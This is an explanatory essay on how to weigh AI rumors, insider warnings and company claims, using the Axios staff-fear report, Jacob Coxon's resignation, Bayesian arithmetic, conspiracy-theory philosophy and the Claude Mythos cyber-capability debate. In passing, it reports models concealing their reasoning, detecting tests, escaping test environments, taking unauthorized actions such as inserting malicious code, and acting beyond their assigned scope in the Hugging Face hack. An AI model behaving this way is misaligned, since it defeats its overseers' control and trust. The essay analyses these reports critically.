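The missed date does not show that The Verge's sources invented it either. A company can drop or delay a plan after it leaks, because of the leak or because the work is late, so a rumor about a plan can be true when the source shares it and false by the time anyone can check. The fact-checkers had only the company's denial to go on, and they treated it as proof even though the company had a stake in the story.

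### "PhD-level super-agents"

In January 2025 a rumor spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. On January 19 Axios reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "PhD-level super-agents", and that Altman would brief US officials privately at the end of the month. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions.

Much of the rest came from OpenAI's own staff. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that employees, including Altman, had been promoting the company's new reasoning models, and that some fans took their teasers as a sign that OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman had also blogged that month that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

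Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued in a post that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train stronger successors, and that OpenAI might have "broken out" and be on its way to AI that improves itself. Branwen wrote that this would explain, among other things, why OpenAI employees had become "almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". Fans could then point to both the employees' posts and Branwen's analysis, though the analysis drew partly on those posts. The technical argument did not depend on the posts, but it was only a reason to expect fast progress, not evidence that OpenAI had already built AGI.

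Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, tried to calm things down on January 17, writing that there was "lots of vague AI hype" and that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Three days later Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". This denial was clearer than "fake news" because it covered both the release and the model's existence. It was also a little more believable, since a chief executive who raises money on the promise of AGI usually gains from excitement. But Altman also had a reason to lower hopes that the next product could not meet.

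Within two weeks OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and deep research, which searches online sources and writes reports. The talk of new agents therefore had some basis in fact, but OpenAI announced no AGI.

### The "alien portals" and a debunking that was wrong

Fact-checkers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real quotation. On April 20, 2026, an X account called UFO mania posted that a former senior OpenAI official had told The New Yorker that the company was building portals to "actually summon aliens". IBTimes UK's *Alien Portal Claim Sparks Panic as 'Open AI Manager' Quote Is Debunked* called this a hoax and reported no record of such a quote in the magazine.

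There almost certainly was one. Nine days before the X post, the podcast host Jon Favreau read Marantz a line that Favreau said came from the New Yorker article. In StationLM's machine-made transcript, the line is "we're building portals from which we're genuinely summoning aliens", attributed to a former OpenAI executive. Marantz did not dispute it. Crooked Media's episode page, *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), also lists the portals as a topic.

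The line was apparently a metaphor. Favreau then said that Altman had put one of the portals in the Middle East, which makes sense if the portals are data centers and the aliens are the AI systems running in them. The X post kept the quotation almost intact but presented it as a literal claim about extraterrestrials. IBTimes UK was right that OpenAI was not summoning aliens, but wrongly concluded that nobody had said the words. The site attributed its findings to unnamed fact-checkers, experts and analysts, so readers could not check the debunking any more easily than the rumor.

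### The Axios report of November 24, 2026

Newspapers and websites can change a claim in much the same way as accounts on X do. The Axios report on employees who fear their companies' unreleased models is a good example because the original and its retellings all appeared on the same day.

Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and sometimes concealed their reasoning.

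Mills cited "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" for this claim. A person can be familiar with a debate without working at either company, and Mills did not say how many of the sources were employees. The number also doesn't show whether the sources are independent. One unnamed researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a prediction, so it can't confirm what any existing model has done.

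Mills did not name the models the employees feared, publish test results or documents, or say how many employees "many" meant. Readers therefore can't tell whether 5% of the staff or most of them hold this view, or whether it is more common at one company than the other.

Some of the background is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack. These events are good evidence that the labs have stronger models than the public can use and that such models can do damage. They are not evidence of how many employees think the models should stay unreleased.

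The report also included qualifications. "Some insiders believe it's fixable," Mills wrote, while others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models. The internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither spokesperson disputed that employees were worried. But companies often avoid contradicting their staff in public, so the lack of a denial does little to confirm the scale of the worry.

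Axios had already made the story more dramatic in its on-page headline, "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". It also supplied a milder version for search results and social media, in which employees "fear" the models are "too unsafe to release". Insiders who think the problem is fixable would presumably disagree with "ever".

### Three retellings in one day

Axios published the report at 5:45 a.m. New York time. Raw Story followed about five hours later with *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), and TMZ published *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) just after noon. Gizmodo published Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026) at 5:15 p.m. The table compares their headlines and openings with those of the Axios report.

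| Version | Main claim in the headline and opening | Qualifiers kept | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, Axios | "Many employees" no longer believe the models can be safely released | "Many"; "according to more than two dozen sources" | "Ever", in the headline |
| Raw Story | Staff are "secretly terrified"; "many employees" no longer believe the models can be safely released | "Many"; the source count, in the second paragraph | "Horror spreads"; "secretly terrified"; "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks |
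| TMZ | Staff are worried about models that "some believe should never be released" | "Some believe"; the source count, in the second paragraph | Doubt about whether a safe release is possible became a view that release should never happen |
| Wright, Gizmodo | Employees are "clashing" with leaders and worry that the systems are "too powerful to ever be safely released" | "Reportedly"; the source count and the sources' anonymity, in the second paragraph | "Many employees" became "rank-and-file employees"; the subheading "Are we the baddies?" |

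All three outlets credited Axios and kept the number of sources. They did worst at conveying that some insiders think the problem is "fixable". TMZ left this out. Raw Story's summary mentioned the insiders who want to stop training but not those who think there is a solution. Wright's Gizmodo version included both camps but said the optimists are "holding fast" to the idea that humanity will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes. That is a much broader belief than thinking today's problem is fixable, and it makes the optimists sound naive.

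None of the three openings included the companies' replies, and TMZ left them out of its story entirely. Axios had put them near the end of its report, where people who skim would probably miss them too. TMZ also made the claim about safety stronger. Mills wrote that the companies had "struggled" to make the models safe enough for release, and TMZ wrote that they had "been unable to do so". TMZ ended by saying that "industry leaders are seriously concerned". This had some basis, since Mills had quoted public warnings from Altman and from Anthropic's alignment lead, but the news in the report was about what employees were saying in private.

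Raw Story's first sentence was close to the original, and most of the exaggeration was in its headline. The headline put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, which suggests that an employee had used those words. Axios's headlines used "too powerful" and "too unsafe". Further down, Raw Story quoted the phrase from an X post by The Tennessee Holler, a progressive outlet reacting to the news.

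Unlike the people in Allport and Postman's experiments, these writers had the original in front of them and linked to it, so forgetting cannot explain the missing qualifiers. They or their editors chose what to emphasize. Readers could follow the link to see what had been changed, but someone who saw only Raw Story's headline in a feed would have had no reason to think any insider was hopeful.

Politicians were retelling the story within hours too. By the time Raw Story published, Casar had written on X that employees at the AI labs "say they're building models too powerful to be safe". He left out the word "many" and didn't mention any disagreement among the employees. He also said the public deserved to hear from them directly. If they testified, Congress could ask what they had seen themselves and how many of their colleagues agreed.

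## How much can an insider's warning prove?

Readers who see an insider's exact words still have to decide how much to believe them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 is a useful case because he made his claims publicly and colleagues still at the company replied under their own names.

### What Coxon wrote and who agreed

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He announced his departure in seven posts on X. He wrote that both companies were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and helps to improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not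 "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

In his most quoted claim, Coxon described other people's beliefs, writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and he objected to private companies making such decisions alone. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a later post in which Coxon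 wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

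Coxon's first post passed 100 million views within days. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that his posts had reached 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Jan Leike's May 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a post that said "the world is in peril" and drew about 1 million views.

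More senior people had made much the same case as Coxon at least four times since 2023, but his post spread further. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon told Wired that the difference was "basically a question of timing", after a summer in which AI models had escaped from test environments. Lichtenberg adds that public anger about data centers had made people receptive to his warning. An availability cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Lichtenberg concludes that the reach of Coxon's post does not make his claim more credible than the earlier ones.

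### Which claims did his colleagues confirm?

Coxon's posts mixed several kinds of statement, and the replies supported some of them much better than others.

| What Coxon claimed | Kind of statement | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| People who build AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | What colleagues believe | Hubinger and Marks confirmed the fear but not the date |
| Executives sound calmer in public than in private | What he heard | Marks wrote that senior staff worry more; Coxon published none of the conversations |
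| Anthropic's staff press on because they trust their rivals less | What colleagues believe | Marks gave the same reason, along with commercial pressure |
| Neither company acts responsibly | What he infers | Both companies' models had broken out of tests that summer; people can disagree about whether that shows irresponsibility |
| AI could cause human extinction | What he predicts | Hubinger and Marks share the fear, but nobody has tested the forecast |

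Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, about six years past Coxon's date. "The people building AI" could also mean almost everyone at the labs or a vocal minority. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (Nolan puts it at more than 1,300) signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. People can want such tools without expecting extinction, so the letter doesn't show how many employees share Coxon's views either.

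Coxon himself acknowledged that these beliefs were not secret. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. That rose to 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is more alarming than a direct comparison suggests.

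Hubinger's reply is excellent evidence that an alignment lead at Anthropic fears extinction, since he knows what he believes, but much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. The Next Web pointed out that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers give far lower figures. The forecast is also vague. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad and what exactly the hazard was. Unless forecasters say which outcomes count, people may still disagree afterward about whether they were right.

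The charge of irresponsibility was also partly a prediction. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

### How far should testimony move a belief?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. In its odds form, the rule is:

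posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a reader's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader hears that a lab's unreleased model has switched off its own monitoring, and thinks this is 5% likely, or odds of 1 to 19. An employee then says it happened. Assume that employees in that position would say so 60% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, for example because they had misread a log. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 10 = 6, so the new odds are 6 to 19, and the probability is 6 / (6 + 19), or 24%.

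Counting cases gives the same answer. In a hypothetical 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. An employee speaks up about 30 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones, so 30 of the 125 claims that reach the reader are true. The testimony raises the chance that a claim is true from 5% to 24%, so the claim is still probably false.

| What the reader hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
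| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One employee says it happened | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Two independent employees say so | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| Three independent employees say so | 216 to 19 | 92% |
| Three employees repeat what they heard at one meeting | 6 to 19 | 24% |

The reader can multiply by 6 for each employee only if the employees' reports are independent, for instance because each saw the monitoring go off in a different test. If all three heard about it from one presenter at one meeting, the second and third reports can reassure the reader that the first employee heard correctly, but they can't show that the presenter was right.

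If exit agreements made employees afraid of the company, the chance of speaking up might fall from 60% to 6% when the problem is real, and from 10% to 1% when it isn't. A warning would be just as convincing as before, because its strength depends only on the ratio between the two chances, which is still six to one. But silence would be much weaker evidence that there is no problem. With the original chances, an employee's silence lowers the probability of a real problem from 5% to about 2%. With the reduced chances, the probability stays close to 5%, because almost everyone keeps quiet either way.

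### What can two dozen sources show?

The same arithmetic applies to the "more than two dozen sources" behind the November 2026 report by Mills. Suppose each source is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twenty-four independent sources would raise the probability of a claim from 5% to 99.9%, but if all 24 were passing on the result of one test, they would raise it only to 7%.

In judging the claim that models are hard to control, the number of separate tests matters more than the number of people who heard about them. Findings from outside the companies are especially useful. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models taking unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source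 project. These findings support the insiders' claim that models sometimes go beyond what people asked of them, but they don't show that nobody can control the models.

A reader also needs to know how many people could have spoken. In a team of twenty whose members each decide independently whether to speak up, with the chances in the example, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one does so even if the claim is false. If it is true, someone almost certainly will. A reader who learns only that somebody on the team is alarmed should therefore raise their estimate that the claim is true from 5% to just under 6%. More than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed the July letter, so these labs are large enough that a few alarmed resignations would be unsurprising whether or not the danger was real.

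Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same company, probably knew many of the same internal results, and were answering a post they had read. Their replies therefore support the extinction forecast much less than those of three independent experts would. The replies may still show how common the fear is among staff. paddo, borrowing a term from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, called them a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they already hold once others have done so. Each new voice in a preference cascade is some evidence of what staff believe, unlike the copying in an information cascade, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

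### Access, expertise and documents

Coxon had worked at two frontier labs and on GPT-4o, a major OpenAI model, but his time at Anthropic was short. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been there four months. That is not long to judge a company's culture, but his short tenure matters less for his claims about OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

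In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Axios argued that because these employees see unreleased models, "it seems reckless not to take them seriously". The same article called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Both can be true, because access makes testimony more valuable but outsiders can't work out by how much.

An insider's access lends most support to claims about what they can observe directly. Coxon said, for instance, that models detecting when they are being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A researcher is well placed to know that, and an outside evaluator with access to the models could test it. The extinction forecast, by contrast, depends on how future systems will behave, which nobody has observed.

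Hubinger and Marks have more relevant expertise than Coxon, whose job was training models rather than making them safe. But expertise in a technology is different from skill at forecasting its effects. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, citing the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, argues that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly become less accurate as they extend further into the future. It adds that the historical rate of human extinction is zero, but describes this as only mildly comforting. No one could have observed any other rate, since extinction would leave nobody to record it.

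Documents can make a claim credible even when readers doubt the person making it. People were right to find the claims about OpenAI's exit agreements more convincing once Vox had the contract, because a genuine contract is unlikely to support a false claim. Coxon published no such documents. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and named no project that anyone could shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, since he revealed no non-public information about the companies' practices.

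There are good replies to part of Forlini's criticism. Coxon was warning mainly about where the race would lead, and no email can prove that. He did mention a possible remedy, the temporary ban. Confidentiality terms may also have kept him from publishing internal material. Forlini herself allowed that his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything first. But her main complaint stands. Coxon could have given outsiders something to check, without revealing a trade secret, by describing the kind of pressure he had seen at OpenAI or saying what event would change his mind.

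### Costly signals and speaking against interest

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a speaker's sincerity because an insincere speaker would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so someone who only wanted to promote it would probably have waited for the equity to vest.

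Resigning at a financial loss is a good but imperfect signal of sincerity. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if talk of all-powerful AI raised the value of the whole industry. He also gave up equity he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he already had. But many people who resigned earlier had worked for years and presumably held vested shares, so they had less to lose by leaving.

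Evidence that an insider is sincere can make a claim more credible, but only up to a point. In the example, suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee is a promoter who would spread the story 60% of the time whether or not it was true. The chance of hearing the story if it is false is then 35%, the average of 10% and 60%. The likelihood ratio falls to 60 / 35, or about 1.7, and the testimony raises the claim's probability from 5% to only 8%. If the employee then gives up a fortune and convinces the reader that he is sincere, the probability returns to 24%. A larger sacrifice can't raise it more, because he could still be honestly mistaken.

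People are also more believable when they speak against their own interest. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them. Hubinger's claim that AI could kill everyone fits that theory because it makes the product sound powerful, but the theory doesn't easily explain why he admitted that his employer has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, especially with a share sale approaching. Amodei's agreement is harder to interpret because, as paddo notes, he accepted Coxon's diagnosis but not the idea of halting training, so he gave up little by agreeing.

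### Why sincere insiders can still be wrong

People who already fear AI may be more likely to work at a lab, particularly on safety. Coxon first came across the argument that AI is dangerous at school, in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. If many of those peers also arrived worried, their worry is weaker evidence of what they found at the lab. For example, 60% of a safety team might express fear if the danger were real, and 50% if it were not. One member's fear would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise the probability of the danger from 5% to just under 6%.

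A warning is better evidence when it comes from someone whose views changed. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, had thought general AI was decades away. He then shortened his estimate and put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Selection can't easily explain this change, though Hinton may have overreacted to what he saw.

The greater worry that Marks reports among senior staff also has two possible explanations. They may know more about the strongest models, or the most committed believers may have joined first and stayed longest. Outsiders could begin to separate these explanations by comparing what employees thought when they joined with what they think now.

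Colleagues also influence one another. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's forecast "absolutely preposterous" and accused him of "huffing the fumes" inside the labs. Lambert thinks Coxon is acting in good faith, but that many frontier lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He says this view is common among his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic.

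But people who share a workplace also share evidence, so their agreement may be a sensible response to results that outsiders haven't seen. Lambert's friends are a social group too, and may have influenced one another just as much. The objection is a good reason not to count a lab's employees as hundreds of separate witnesses, but it doesn't show that their belief is false.

Finally, people who leave may have grievances or new ambitions. Coxon told Wired that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing or regulatory body, and Gizmodo observed that he would now have more choices. He had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting, so he expected some attention, though Lambert doubts that anyone foresaw how much. There is little sign that Coxon had a grievance, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. A grievance can also count in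 a speaker's favor, because people who have seen real wrongdoing are often angry about it. These concerns about people who leave do not apply to Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who had not left.

### The dispute over the forecast

Two reasonable people can hear the same testimony and still disagree widely because their prior beliefs differed. With a likelihood ratio of 6, someone who gave the claim a 20% chance moves to 60%, while someone who gave it a 0.1% chance moves only to 0.6%. Lambert is closer to the second person. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously.

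Lambert's main argument is about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In September 2026 he wrote that this idea understates the human bottlenecks in building models, and that AI which is superhuman at math and software remains weak at intuition and creativity. He therefore expects "lossy self-improvement", with real but smaller gains. He grants that many insiders bet on AI early and have been "right again and again" about its capabilities, but says this does not make their next forecast right. Their record should still give some weight to their predictions about what models will be able to do, but less to their predictions of extinction, because being right about a model's abilities doesn't show that someone can judge whether people will keep control of it.

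Lambert argued that the agents in the Hugging Face hack were, roughly, pursuing the task people had given them. A reader of Interconnects replied that the hack had already shown a substantial loss of control without any recursive self-improvement. The reader said that pursuing the assigned task isn't enough for safety, since people will sometimes give powerful systems mistaken or malicious instructions. The reader also quoted METR and Redwood Research's finding that the agents knew the hack was out of scope and sometimes expressed hesitation, but that this "very rarely limited their behavior".

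The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the insiders mean what they say, and is angry about it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from a narrow kind of agent. Developers give it hacking tools, remove the language model's guardrails, place few limits on its actions and leave it running unsupervised for days. He thinks companies could stop building such agents and lose almost no revenue, and that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. He notes that ordinary coding agents seem much safer, since OpenAI found no high-severity incidents in tens of millions of records of their activity.

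That last figure comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it, just as they can't check much of the insiders' testimony. Newport is also guessing when he says that Hubinger was "likely" referring to these agents. Hubinger wrote about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, and Newport doubts that agents built on language models can reach it on their own. If Newport is right, companies could remove most of the danger by giving up one kind of product. But if these agents can become superintelligent, removing today's hacking tools would not be enough, because a superintelligent system might find or build its own.

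## Which accusations of hidden motives and secret campaigns held up?

Newport thinks the insiders are sincere. Other critics say the warnings are a sales pitch or that rich donors fund them, while safety advocates accuse the AI industry of running covert campaigns of its own. Most of these accusations are conspiracy theories in the neutral sense, and philosophers disagree about whether that alone is a reason to doubt them.

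### Are conspiracy theories suspect as a class?

*Generalists* think people can judge conspiracy theories as a class, and usually consider the class a bad one, while *particularists* think people have to judge each theory on its own evidence. According to Dentith and Tsapos, Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor drew this distinction in 2010, and most philosophers working on the subject are now particularists.

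Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made a well-known case in 2009 for being suspicious of conspiracy theories. They accepted that some are true, but argued that big secrets rarely last in open societies and that believers often rely on a few poor sources. Quassim Cassam went further in a 2019 book, reserving the term "conspiracy theory" for speculative, amateurish theories that mainly serve as political propaganda.

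Brian Keeley's 1999 essay *Of Conspiracy Theories* is about theories that remain unproven after years of investigation. To keep believing one, a person has to suppose that more and more journalists and officials are lying, until there is hardly anyone left to trust. Some writers therefore count Keeley as a generalist, someone who considers conspiracy theories suspect as a class. He has resisted the label, and *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (Dentith, 2022) lists him among the philosophers who defend conspiracy theories against blanket criticism.

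Much of the dispute is about definitions. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that if a conspiracy theory is any hypothesis about a secret plot, anyone who knows some history will agree that some are true. If the term covers only far-fetched theories, generalism is almost as obviously right. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, also call the disagreement in its current form merely verbal. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, takes a middle position, arguing that four features count against any theory that has them.

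*Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes the psychologists Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, who hold that a single conspiracy theory may well be true but that conspiracy theories as a class are more likely to be false than other beliefs. In Bayesian terms, this is a claim about prior odds, which good evidence can outweigh, as the contract did for OpenAI's exit agreements.

### Would somebody have talked?

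People often dismiss large plots by saying that somebody would have talked. The physicist David Robert Grimes turned this idea into a formula. In its simplest form, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance that a secret has leaked as:

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L is the probability that the plot has leaked after t years, N is the number of people who know about it, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year.

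To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it came out. The lowest of the three estimates was about four leaks per million people per year (p = 0.00000409), and the highest was 60 times that.

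The original paper mishandled groups that shrink as their members die. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. In one corrected example, 1,328 people with an average age of 40 take part in a single secret event.

1. Under Grimes's mortality curve, about 1,257 of them are alive on average over the next ten years.
2. With 1,257 people, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1,257, or about 0.0051.
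3. Over ten years, that adds up to 0.051.
4. The chance of exposure within ten years is therefore 1 − e^(−0.051), or about 5%.

Bigger plots are much harder to keep secret. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in 3.7 years.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives several reasons to distrust such numbers. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, so his sample may overstate how often people talk. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his cautious estimates elsewhere outweighed it. He also counted the staff of whole institutions, although a moon hoax might have needed only a few hundred people to know the truth.

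Hagen's best objection is that a leak may not expose anything. In 2006 the AT&T technician Mark Klein said his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke up, but most people paid little attention until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

Even if Grimes's formula were exactly right, it could not rule out small or short plots. It gives a secret shared by ten people a 0.008% chance of exposure over two years, or 0.5% with the highest leak rate. "Somebody would have talked" is therefore a fair objection to the idea that thousands of lab employees are faking their fear, but not to the idea that a few consultants are running a fake account.

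### Are warnings about dangerous models marketing?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, but held back the full version because people might use it for fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Seven years later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. About two months later, Anthropic made a model from the same family generally available with added safeguards.

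The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described this as a single routine of "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had moved to Anthropic, and that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, had made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it.

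The announcements and release dates are public, but the alleged motive is an inference. OpenAI's November 2019 report suggests that the company had overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2. That could have been a sincere mistake, and the staged release may itself have limited misuse.

The claims about Mythos are easier to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) said the model showed a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. But an unnamed industry figure with access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, said in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) that some of the company's public statements "were exaggerated" and that the model simply did coding tasks better than earlier ones. Anthropic replied that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the worst vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla alone had fixed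 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

Outside tests support part of Anthropic's claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The research group Epoch AI then reviewed all the public evidence it could find for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates the two skills an attacker needs, which are discovering a weakness in software and then developing an *exploit*, a way of using it.

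The improvement on exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had found the two models about equal, but they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The index depends partly on Anthropic, since one of the benchmarks that showed a big jump was the company's own.

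Epoch AI could not tell how much vulnerability discovery had changed. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding vulnerabilities.

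Some of the impressive figures also need context. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview achieved a full exploit 72% of the time against a copy of Firefox that lacked some of its usual defenses. Nearly all of those successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, the rate fell to 4.4%.

Anthropic was right about exploits, but its claim about discovery remains unsettled. Marcus's observation that "the world has not ended" does little to show whether the model was dangerous or overhyped, because Anthropic had restricted access to it and its partners were fixing their software in the meantime. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of alarmism about the model, put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

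Even without these tests, a motive to exaggerate would not have shown that the claim was false. If a company would announce a dangerous model whether or not it had one, its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should neither raise nor lower readers' estimate of how likely the claim is. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport recommends almost entirely discounting what AI companies say about their own models. That is reasonable advice about company statements, but it gives no reason to discount a government institute's tests.

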